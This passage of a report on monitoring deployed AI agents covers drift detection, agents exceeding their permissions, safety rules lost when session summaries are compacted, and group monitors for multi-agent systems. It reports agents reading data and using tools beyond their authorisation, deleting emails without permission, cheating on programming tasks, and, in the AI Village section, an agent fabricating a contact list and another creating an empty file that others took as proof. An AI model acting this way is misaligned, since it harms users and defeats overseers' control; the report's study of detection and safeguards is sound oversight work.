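This works only if the checks are frequent enough. Li replaced one judge model with a slightly more lenient one. With 50 fixed items and a check after every 20 live ones, the monitor detected the change in only 7% of runs. In another experiment, Li made the judge much harsher. With the same infrequent checks, the monitor wrongly attributed the judge's change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset. With 200 fixed items and a check after every five live ones, it made this error in none.

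### A shift in inputs without worse performance

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. An AI model checked each image for signs of 14 conditions. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. A separate monitor compared recent images and the model's outputs with earlier ones, without using the correct diagnoses.

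When the first wave of COVID-19 reached the hospitals in March 2020, previously rare lung patterns became common, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. The monitor detected this shift in inputs after a delay. The model's average AUROC stayed roughly level, so an insurer or hospital that treated the alarm as proof of worse performance would have been wrong by this measure.

The stable average is weaker evidence that the model was safe for every patient. Software had extracted the reference diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and it could have made different errors during the pandemic. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a decline in one. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more.

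Input monitors also detect some changes more readily than others. The combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. With 500 images in each group, the monitor detected none of the tested increases in the share of men, but with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect that many images. The monitor also didn't correct for the number of significance tests it ran, so some of its alarms could have come from chance.

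Badea and colleagues separated change from harm more directly by altering the internal numbers that two X-ray models use to represent an image, in ways guaranteed to leave the outputs the same. A monitor of those internal numbers raised an alarm for all six alterations, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 simulated changes to the images, such as blur and noise, the internal monitor raised alarms in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

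Changes in the outputs better predicted a rise in the error of the predicted probabilities, while an internal signal best predicted a drop in AUROC. Neither signal can therefore replace checking some predictions against the correct answers. Both models were below the study's minimum standard of accuracy before the experiment began, so its alarm rates may not apply to models good enough for hospital use.

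Kore and colleagues sensibly propose using input alarms as a trigger for collecting correct diagnoses and measuring performance again. The hospital then pays for expert labels when it has a reason to doubt the old results. It still needs occasional random checks, because a model can get worse while its inputs stay the same. Published experience with such arrangements is limited. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe 17 algorithms that a Mayo Clinic team had put into clinical use, and found few practical reports from others on monitoring such algorithms.

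### Many measures and subgroups at once

The insurer could watch six measures for each of ten customer groups, which would take 60 control charts. If each chart gives a false alarm once every nine months on average, and the charts are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on about 20% of days. Helm and colleagues note that charting every agent separately creates the same burden.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of measures. Li uses it for e-processes. With 60 measures and a total false alarm chance of 5%, each measure's wealth must reach 1,200 instead of 20. For CUSUM, the equivalent adjustment raises the threshold from 11.5 to about 15.6, and the delay in detecting a rise to 0.9% grows from 5,000 answers to about 6,750. The correction is stricter than necessary when measures move together,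 as complaints and harmful answers often do.

Small group size delays detection far more than the correction does. A group that gets 100 answers a day would take more than two months to supply 6,750. But a monitor of only the overall rate would never detect the problem in the earlier example, where Portuguese-speaking customers got harmful answers 6% of the time while the overall rate stayed at 0.4%. A CUSUM for that group alone, tuned to a rise of that size, would raise an alarm in about a day and a half, even with the higher threshold.

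Li found the same pattern in a simulated decline that affected one score on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild version, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic and score did detect it.

More detail also makes a monitor harder for people to use. Kore and colleagues found that scores for individual conditions were more sensitive than averages, but also very noisy and tiring to follow. Before launch, the insurer can limit the number of charts by choosing the groups and measures where a decline would do the most harm. It can check the rest less often, with tests that need stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

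## When an agent exceeds its permissions during a task

An agent can go outside its limits within a single task, even when its model and software remain as approved. Each step brings in information that can make a further step look useful, so the agent's actions may gradually spread beyond what the user asked for. A monitor that counts harmful answers needs hours or days of data to show a change, which can be too slow to catch this during the task.

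*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this *authorization drift*. The name is slightly misleading, because the agent may not have changed since its approval. It may overstep in the same way every time it gets a certain kind of task. Comparing two versions would then show no difference, so testers have to compare the agent's actions with its permissions rather than with its past behaviour.

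### The authorization boundary

Cao and colleagues write the authorization boundary for a request as *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*), where the letters stand for the permitted data, tools, scope and duration. Suppose a customer asks the claims assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe.

| Part | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Data (*D*) | Her household policy | Her husband's motor policy |
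| Tools (*T*) | The policy search | The tool that opens a claim |
| Scope (*S*) | Answering the question | Reviewing all her insurance |
| Time (*H*) | Until she has her answer | Checking the policy again next week |

A run is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. For each action, *φ*(*a*ᵢ, *B*) is 1 if the action falls outside the boundary *B* and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has overstepped if any of these values is 1. If the assistant searches the household policy, then reads the husband's policy, then opens a claim, the values are 0, 1 and 1. The definition excludes cases where an attacker has planted instructions for the agent.

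In Cao and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, and a compliant agent uses only that. A noncompliant agent first queries the private history in the customer database, then searches a manager's mailbox for details that would improve the draft. Both agents produce an email, and the noncompliant agent's may be better. Someone who reviewed only the finished email might see nothing wrong, so the evidence has to come from the log of tool calls.

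Nobody told the second agent to stay out of the mailbox, but Cao and colleagues derive the boundary partly from implicit professional norms, such as the expectation that an assistant reads only what a task requires. That is a reasonable standard for judging an agent, but a monitor can check the boundary only if the developer has written it down.

### A benchmark built from temptations

Cao and colleagues' benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven areas, including cloud computing, finance and security. Each task is meant to have a permitted route that works but takes some effort, along with several tempting shortcuts, usually six. The temptation comes from what the agent finds through permitted steps. For example, an agent summarising a financial report finds a reference to an upcoming board meeting, which could lead it to open the confidential minutes even though the text contains no instruction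 to do so.

The evaluation covers 25,207 runs by 13 models from five families, none of them from OpenAI or Google. An AI judge decided whether the agent had completed the task, while a fixed rule compared its tool calls with a list of violations. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
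| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The six most capable models each completed at least 90% of their runs and overstepped their permissions in 43% to 61%. Skill alone does not explain the difference between them, since the two Qwen models in the table were almost equally successful but the larger one overstepped 17 percentage points less often.

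The violations were usually avoidable, though not necessarily by every model. Across eight models with up to 32 runs per task, 86% of the 644 tasks analysed were completed at least once without overstepping. Of the other 89 tasks, 54 were never completed by any model, and 35 were completed only by overstepping.

Agents tended to read too much data in the first half of a run and to widen the task or continue too long in the second. A developer could therefore restrict lookups early on and check later whether the agent has already finished. When one of the three models with the highest rates overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in about 85% of its attempts at that task. A certifier who runs each task a few times before approval therefore has a good chance of seeing the problem.

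### What the rates leave out

These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues selected tasks that tempt agents to overstep. Two models each tried every draft task four times, and a task passed automatically only if at least two of the eight runs overstepped. Only 22% of drafts met this condition at first. An AI critic then revised the tasks that failed, and people reviewed those that still failed after three rounds. One of the two models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest rate, perhaps partly because its own mistakes had helped to select the tasks.

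A human reviewer checked 20 finished tasks and found a feasible permitted route in 14, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The reviewer also applied a stricter standard than whether some model had once succeeded, requiring every step to be necessary and the route to meet all the success criteria. Still, some violations may have come from faulty tasks. The audit also found no explicit prohibition in any of the 20 instructions, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model guesses unstated limits.

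An agent may rarely exceed its permissions simply because it does little. For example, a claims assistant that answered every question with "please call us" would never open a file it shouldn't. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 26% of the tasks even when it stayed within its permissions.

The same problem can make a safeguard look better than it is. Cao and colleagues tested having the model write a plan and then carry it out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of exceeding its permissions fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs that were both successful and compliant also fell, from 37% to about 21%. Developers who report fewer violations should therefore also report the share of runs that were both successful and compliant.

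### How a summary can delete a rule

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long session approaches this limit, the software around the model usually has a model summarise the history, then continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has that rule.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their session history is compacted, using nine tasks and seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. With the full history available, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of sessions on average, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

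In 405 sessions, some with text planted to push the rule out of the summary, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of those it dropped. Session length alone did not cause the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout a long uncompressed session, broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and obeyed it again when he put it back.

Whether an agent breaks rules can depend more on the model that writes its summaries than on the model that acts on them. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An approval should therefore cover the summariser too. If a supplier replaced the summariser with a cheaper one, the agent could start breaking rules even though its main model had not changed.

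Violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending cap or an approved region for servers, rose from zero to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose only to 6%, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. Chen also found no increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many frameworks don't summarize. For the claims assistant, "never promise a payment" would be safe in the system message, but a request the customer makes during the conversation, such as "don't discuss this claim with my husband", would still be at risk.

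In a similar test in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion from an inbox and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards they prompted it to continue but did not give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule. When they repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

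### How often rules disappear

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long conversations and research sessions, and found that only 17% survived on average. The test was harsh because the average includes two simple compression methods that kept almost nothing, and many of the histories were artificially stitched together from shorter sessions on similar topics. In one set of sessions, survival reached about 90% when the history was a tenth as long. But even with 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

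Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable figure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In 44 real programming sessions, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. But while summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, they dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, which is the form a safety limit usually takes.

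Losses also build up because each summary draws on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first summary left out 0.9 rules on average and the tenth left out 1.9, despite instructions to keep constraints in the summaries. Results differed widely between models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

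A performance test might not reveal any of this. Forcing compaction earlier barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because an agent can reread its files to recover its progress but cannot look up a forgotten rule. A lost rule is also not the cause of every violation, since cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

The remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. Chen's software saved each rule and added it back word for word after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The rule took up about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages, and at least 90% of them reached the agent. A monitor can also compare such a list with the text the agent receives and raise an alarm before the agent acts if a rule is missing.

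### Does drift within a session level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that a model inevitably moves further from its instructions as a conversation continues. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. The distance between them, *D*, is zero if the probabilities are identical. They describe its path as:

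*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the model's systematic tendency to move away or back, *η* is random variation, and *δ* is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If *g* becomes negative when the distance *D* is large, *D* settles around a stable level.

In one test, models had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user kept pushing for a chattier style. The distance, *D*, fluctuated over eight turns but did not keep growing. To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line, *a* + *bD*, to the change from one turn to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the expected change is zero when *D* is 29.2 ÷ 1.43, or about 20.4. With reminders, the stable level fell to 17.6 for this model but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

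The negative slope doesn't show that some force pulls the model back. If the distance at each turn were independent noise around a fixed level, *b* would be about −1, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was −1.05. The data do support the claim that nothing built up over eight turns, but the models were small and already old, and the rules concerned style.

The compaction results are compatible with this, because Dongre and colleagues studied short conversations in which the original instructions remained available, whereas compaction can remove them. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the loss of rules slowed only as it approached the maximum, with 2.65 of the three rules missing by the thirtieth summary.

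An agent's error rate can be stable and still unsafe, because a single forbidden action crosses the limit and the chance of taking one grows with the length of the task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit, the chance of at least one violation in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stable rate is predictable, but the developer would still have to lower it or block the forbidden actions.

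### Checking actions or scoring similarity

The most direct way to detect a violation is to check each tool call against the agent's permissions. Software between the agent and its tools can do this before the call takes effect. If the claims assistant tries to open the husband's policy while answering his wife's question, the software can block the call and raise an alarm. Permissions have to be set for each request, because the same call would be allowed if the husband had asked.

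Cao and colleagues' detector uses a list of forbidden calls, and they acknowledge that it misses unlisted violations. It could also raise false alarms, since their audit found that some entries lacked a required detail and might match too many calls. A developer can instead list the permitted calls and block everything else. This stops unauthorized calls that nobody foresaw, but also legitimate ones. Neither approach catches misuse of data the agent was allowed to read, or a promise of payment in its written answer, without another check on the text.

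A similarity score needs no exact list. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a detector for programming agents that works without access to the model's internals. Its developer or users write about 25 sentences describing good practice and 25 describing known mistakes, such as "I hardcode the API key into the file because the project is small". Software converts these sentences and each user message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates:

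score = average similarity to the 3 closest good sentences − average similarity to the 3 closest bad ones

Suppose a message has similarities of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44 to the closest good sentences, and 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49 to the closest bad ones. The averages are 0.47 and 0.51, so the score is −0.04, which triggers an alarm because it is below the threshold of −0.032. A similarity of 0.538 or more to any single bad sentence also triggers an alarm.

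On messages from real sessions that an AI judge had labelled, the detector gave a worse score to a randomly chosen bad message than to a good one 83% of the time. On an artificial test set, this figure was only 51%, no better than chance, when the detector's sentences were abstract maxims such as "verify before claiming done". Rewriting them as concrete actions raised it to 79%.

The main weakness of the Compass detector is that it scores what the user writes, not what the agent does. The two approaches would therefore miss different events:

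| Event | Check on each tool call | Similarity score on user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for an email draft, the agent searches a manager's mailbox | Detects it if the boundary excludes the mailbox | Probably misses it, because the request is ordinary |
| The agent gets the same information through an unlisted tool | Misses it with a list of forbidden calls; detects it with a list of permitted ones | Probably misses it |
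| A summary drops "don't delete anything yet", the user writes "continue", and the agent deletes emails | Detects it if the check has its own copy of the rule | Probably misses it |
| A user asks the agent to put a password in a file | Misses it unless a rule covers that action | Probably detects it, because it resembles a known mistake |

A third kind of monitor learns from healthy runs and looks for departures from them. It can catch violations nobody has listed, but Hafez and colleagues point out that it may miss changes in situations the healthy runs did not cover. It would also fail to detect an agent that had exceeded its permissions from the start, if the developers had treated those runs as healthy.

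For the claims assistant, the check on tool calls should come first, because it examines the actions that the limit restricts and can stop them in time. A similarity score could help choose which sessions a person reads, but it is a poor safeguard on its own. The Compass software adds its warning to the text the agent receives. When Wang tested this on six commercial models, the warnings made the models better at resisting fabrication but had no significant overall effect on the three other behaviours, including refusal of destructive requests.

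## When several AI systems drift together

A check on each tool call covers one agent at a time. If the insurer divides its claims work among several agents, each can pass its own checks while the group breaks a limit. Suppose a customer writes "don't discuss this claim with my husband", and her claim then goes through ten hand-overs, from the agent that reads her message to the one that writes to the household. If each hand-over preserves her instruction 99% of the time, and losses occur independently, the chance that it survives all ten is:

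0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About 10% of such chains lose the instruction. To keep the loss below 1%, each of the ten hand-overs would have to be 99.9% reliable. A certifier would need about 3,000 tests without a loss to show that reliability for one hand-over with 95% confidence, or 30,000 for all ten. Testing the whole chain would take only about 300 runs without a loss, and the result would hold even if losses at different hand-overs were not independent.

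*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, cites a study by Barrak of a chain of AI agents with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

A second opinion also helps less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, if the insurer accepted any answer that two agents agreed on, it would miss most of the cases in which both were wrong.

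### Rules that lose their force between agents

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, define *constraint drift* as the loss of a safety rule's operational force while a group of agents carries out a task. A rule has operational force if it meets four conditions:

- It is available to the agent at the moment of acting.
- It is attached to the authority under which the agent acts.
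- Software can check the effect of the action against it.
- Someone can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

A rule can lose this force and still appear in the first instructions and the final explanation. Constraint drift, like authorization drift, can occur without a change from the baseline.

Li and colleagues describe five overlapping forms, mostly with examples from programming agents. The right-hand column applies them to the claims work.

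| Form | Possible failure in the claims group |
|---|---|
| Memory | A summary shortens the customer's instruction to "prefers email" |
| Authority | An agent that may only read policies gets another agent to change one |
| Information flow | A repair firm's booking agent receives a customer's medical details |
| Accountability | The log shows that an agent closed a claim, but not on whose authority |
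| Optimisation | Agents mark difficult claims as withdrawn because training rewarded closed claims |

To measure the third form, Li and colleagues used AgentLeak, a dataset of 4,979 recorded multi-agent tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. They looked for forbidden disclosures in the final answers, the messages between agents and shared memory. They then replayed the recordings with two safeguards, one that filtered only the final answers and one that checked all three channels.

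| Share of tasks with a leak | No safeguard | Filter on final answers | Check on all three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |

Without a safeguard, 41.7% of the tasks leaked information only between agents inside the group, so a certifier who read only the final answers would have missed it. Filtering the final answers made the system look about nine times safer, but total exposure stayed almost the same. Some internal leaks may do little harm, for example if the receiving agent belongs to the same company and deletes the data. But they still break the disclosure rule, and copies of the data can spread further.

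The replay edited old recordings, so it does not show how agents would respond to the edits. An agent that received a message with a missing field might ask for it again, guess it or abandon the task. In a further test on the recordings, the strictest policy stopped every leak but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and allowed leaks in 1.7% of tasks.

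The previous section's remedy for lost rules was to store them separately from the conversation. Li and colleagues propose something similar for hand-overs:

1. The software turns each rule into a signed record with a scope, an expiry date and a version number.
2. When an agent proposes a critical action, the software works out what the action would read, change or disclose.
3. It compares this with the current rules and with the authority that the agent received.
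4. It allows or blocks the action and logs the reason in a form that would expose later edits.

They sketch a proof that every completed critical action has passed these checks, assuming that no critical action bypasses the software and that the software correctly identifies each action's effects. A tool with an undocumented side effect would break the second assumption. Software can enforce a specific rule such as "send nothing about this claim to the husband's address", but a vague one such as "be careful with this data" needs human judgement.

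### Beliefs that agents reinforce in one another

A group of AI systems can also go wrong without losing a rule. Reid and colleagues define *shared-understanding drift* as agents in a common environment adapting to one another until their shared vocabulary, conventions or records no longer match the facts or the task. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

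Suppose an AI agent handling insurance claims writes in the shared notes that a flood claim needs two photographs, although the policy requires none. A second agent requests the photographs, and a third delays the claim because they are missing. The agents all agree, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error. The insurer would have to compare the notes with the policy.

Reid and colleagues' main example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them there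 was no list.

This case began with a single fabrication, and the definition also covers drift with no identifiable first error, but the case is still useful for judging safeguards. The agents came from different companies, so mixing models did not prevent the problem. A record of who created each file, and from what source, would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. Reid and colleagues add that existing tests measure how easily agents adopt a wrong belief, but not how strongly they then resist correction.

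### Who can observe the group

Detecting drift in a group of AI agents requires access to the messages, memories and files they share. Reid and colleagues sort groups into three *governance tiers* by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Example | What each party can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The insurer runs all the claims agents | The insurer can log every message, memory and tool call |
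| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | The insurer's agents book repairs with repair firms' agents on a shared platform | Each firm can inspect its own agents; the platform can record traffic between firms if the rules allow it |
| Open: no central authority | A customer's personal agent negotiates with the insurer's agents | The insurer has its own logs and the messages it receives |

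A system can change tier without any change to its software. The insurer may have built its claims group for human customers, but if a customer sends an agent to write on her behalf, the group includes a member that the insurer does not govern. The insurer may not know that the writer is an agent. A certifier who approved the group assuming that people would write to it would need to reconsider that assumption.

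Full logs make it easier to trace a failure, but they may not identify a single system at fault. Reid and colleagues use the term *diffuse causation* for harm that arises when many individually reasonable actions interact. Monitoring the group as a whole can reveal such harm before anyone has worked out its cause.

### A control chart for a group of agents

Helm and colleagues adapt the control chart to this task. Their method needs no access to the agents' internals, but someone must be able to question every agent regularly. The insurer can do this with its own agents, and a federated platform could make it a condition of membership. In an open environment, owners have no obligation to let their agents be questioned.

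The chart works as follows:

1. **Ask the same questions.** At each check, every agent answers a fixed set of questions, if possible several times.
2. **Turn the answers into numbers.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists from repeated answers.
3. **Measure distances.** For every pair of agents and dates, the software calculates how far apart the answers are. It also compares each agent with itself on other dates.
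4. **Draw a map.** The software gives each agent on each date a position, so that agents with similar answers lie close together. In the experiments this map was a line.
5. **Summarise the group.** The software compares the whole set of positions on one date with the set on every other date. The result is one number per date, and similar numbers mean that the group was in a similar state.
6. **Set control limits.** An alarm goes off if the latest number lies too many standard deviations from the average of a reference period, as on an ordinary control chart.

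Suppose three claims agents have positions 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 at approval, and 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 a month later. The agents are as close to one another as before, so a search for an outlier would find nothing. But the group has moved by 0.5, which the chart can detect.

The chart does not show which agent is responsible. The published version also calculates each position using data from all dates, including later ones. A live version would have to place each new reading on a map drawn from earlier data, and an agent that was already faulty then would distort the map.

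### Fixed and rolling baselines

The reference period determines which changes the chart can detect. A fixed baseline always uses the same early period, while a rolling baseline uses the most recent readings.

In the earlier example of steady drift, the claims assistant's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.40% by 0.02 percentage points a month. Suppose the insurer scores all 60,000 answers each month. If it compares each month only with the one before, chance can produce differences of about 0.1 points, so a rise of 0.02 points would trigger an alarm in fewer than one month in a hundred. Comparing each month with the approved 0.40% instead puts the alarm level at about 0.48% and gives the insurer a better than 90% chance of an alarm by the fifth month, when the true rate reaches the 0.5% limit.

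This example seems to favour the fixed baseline, but when agents learn from their surroundings, a fixed baseline can flag useful learning as drift. In Helm and colleagues' main simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, exchanged answers to 50 questions. The right answers to ten of these changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers ended up at about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Those that updated their memories did much better, so most of their change was useful learning.

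A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as these agents learned. With a rolling baseline of 200 readings, the chart stayed mostly within its limits. The simulation then included one agent that began to give false answers. The rolling chart clearly detected this change when it was abrupt, but raised few alarms when it was gradual, even though the other agents absorbed false answers and their accuracy settled at a lower level.

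A rolling baseline eventually absorbs any lasting shift. After a sudden change, the latest readings at first differ from the older ones in the reference period. Once 200 new readings have arrived, the reference period contains only readings from after the change, and an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had happened. Replacing the chart with CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, does not solve this if it also uses a rolling baseline.

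The evidence for the different parts of this argument varies in strength.

| Status | Claim | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | With a rolling baseline, some gradual harmful changes can move the group while the alarm rate stays near normal | Assumes independent readings from an unchanging distribution, and a regular link between false answers and the group's movement |
| Proved | With a fixed baseline, a large enough legitimate change causes false alarms | Assumes a long, stable reference period |
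| Simulated | Rolling charts adapt to learning and detect abrupt faults much better than gradual ones | Simple agents that only exchange answers |
| Conjectured | No monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change | No proof yet |

Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not meet the first assumption. They also overstate the chance of a false alarm with a fixed baseline, putting it close to 100% once the change exceeds the control limit. When the change is just beyond the limit, each reading has only about a 50% chance of causing a false alarm, although repeated readings would soon produce one. Their proof also does not show that a fixed baseline detects every harmful change.

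Repeat runs of the experiment used up to 100,000 simulated agents and replaced the language model with a simple rule to save money. In one network, 100 faulty agents spread a false answer to 57% of the others, with no more alarms than in a healthy network. In another set of runs, with fewer questions, the false answer reached every agent and alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent in the larger networks. The rolling chart can therefore sometimes detect gradual change, but a lack of extra alarms is weak evidence that a group is healthy.

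The insurer can use both baselines. A rolling chart would detect sudden faults, and a fixed one would show how far the group had moved since approval. If the fixed chart raised an alarm, a person would need to decide whether the accumulated change was legitimate.

Knowing the correct answers would make that decision easier. Some answers stay fixed, such as what a given policy covers, and the insurer can check these against the policy. Others change, such as which repair firms have free appointments, and the insurer can check these against today's records. These checks could separate much of the useful learning from harmful change, but Helm and colleagues did not test them, and many questions have no reliable answer key.

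### Following the dependencies between agents

When a monitor finds a fault in one agent, the insurer also has to decide which other agents to distrust. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a map of agents for banks, with an arrow from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output. If A fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that can be reached from A by following the arrows.

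Narayanan and Nagaraj give an example with 17 simulated agents. When the agent that manages trades fails, the software blocks six others and leaves ten running. One of the six also receives data from a healthy agent, but the software still blocks it because part of its input comes from the failed one. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of a failure. This follows from the blocking rule itself, so the proof shows that the rule is consistent. It doesn't show that every blocked agent has faulty data.

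The map's accuracy depends on the list of connections. Agents often send work back to one another, which creates loops, so the map shows each round as a separate set of points. Undeclared connections are a bigger problem. In the AI Village, the empty file passed a false belief between agents without any message, so a map of messages alone would have missed that connection.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also monitor the reasoning that each agent writes before it acts. An agent could keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons changed, and a count of approvals would miss this. The monitor converts each written reasoning text into a list of numbers and compares two averages: one from a set of approved examples and one from the latest 100 texts. The distance between them is:

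*D* = 1 − cosine similarity

*D* is zero when the averages point in exactly the same direction. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the paper treats a large *D* as a reason for review rather than proof of a fault.

#### Calibrating the threshold

Even a healthy agent will have a *D* above zero, because both averages contain chance variation. For the most critical agents, the approved set has 500 texts. The authors set the threshold as follows:

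1. Draw 500 texts at random from the approved set, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Draw another 100 in the same way and average those.
3. Calculate *D* between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

This is a *matched bootstrap*, since the random samples are the same sizes as those in live monitoring. A common shortcut is to split the 500 approved texts into two halves and compare them. But averages of 250 texts are much steadier than an average of 100. The noise in *D* depends on the sum of one divided by each sample size:

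- live monitoring: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012
- two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

The shortcut therefore underestimates the normal distance by a third. In this simulation each text has 128 numbers, and *D* for a healthy agent varies little around its average. The shortcut's threshold is about a fifth below that average, so healthy agents exceeded it roughly 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Certifiers therefore need to use the same sample sizes in the null test as in the real test.

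With the matched threshold, all ten healthy agents in the simulation were below the threshold, at 0.6 to 0.9 times its value, while the failed agent and the six blocked ones were at 3.3 to 8.3 times. But Narayanan and Nagaraj generated random lists of numbers instead of running language models, then added a large shift to exactly those seven agents. The result shows that the software detects a large planted change, but not how well it would detect a small one or whether faults in real agents spread along the map.

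Under the proposed response to an alarm, if *D* is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps running. If *D* is higher, or a review takes too long, the software stops the agent and blocks the agents downstream of it. Because the approved examples are a fixed baseline, an agent that learns better ways to reason could trigger the same response as one that gets worse.

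### Simulated forecasts of decline

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures of a group's behaviour into a single stability index from 0 to 1. The measures include how similar the answers are over time, which tools the agents use, how many messages a hand-over takes and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

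Rath reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable groups and 50.6% in drifting ones. Rath modelled the behaviour of well-known language models and set the correct answers through the simulation's own parameters, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The very small *p*-values do not show that these assumptions are accurate, because running a simulation more often only makes its output more precise.

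Some of the reported harm also follows from how the index is defined. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in drifting groups, but the index used to identify those groups already counts interventions. The figures are best treated as hypotheses to test on real agents.

A single index can also hide a failure. One of the 12 measures, whether agents keep to their assigned roles, contributes about 8% of the total. If a group started at 0.94 and this measure fell to zero, the index would still be about 0.86, well above the alarm threshold. Under another measure, more agreement between agents counts as a sign of stability, but in shared-understanding drift agents can agree because they have all adopted the same mistake. An insurer that used Rath's list would do better to chart the measures separately.

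### The Hugging Face incident

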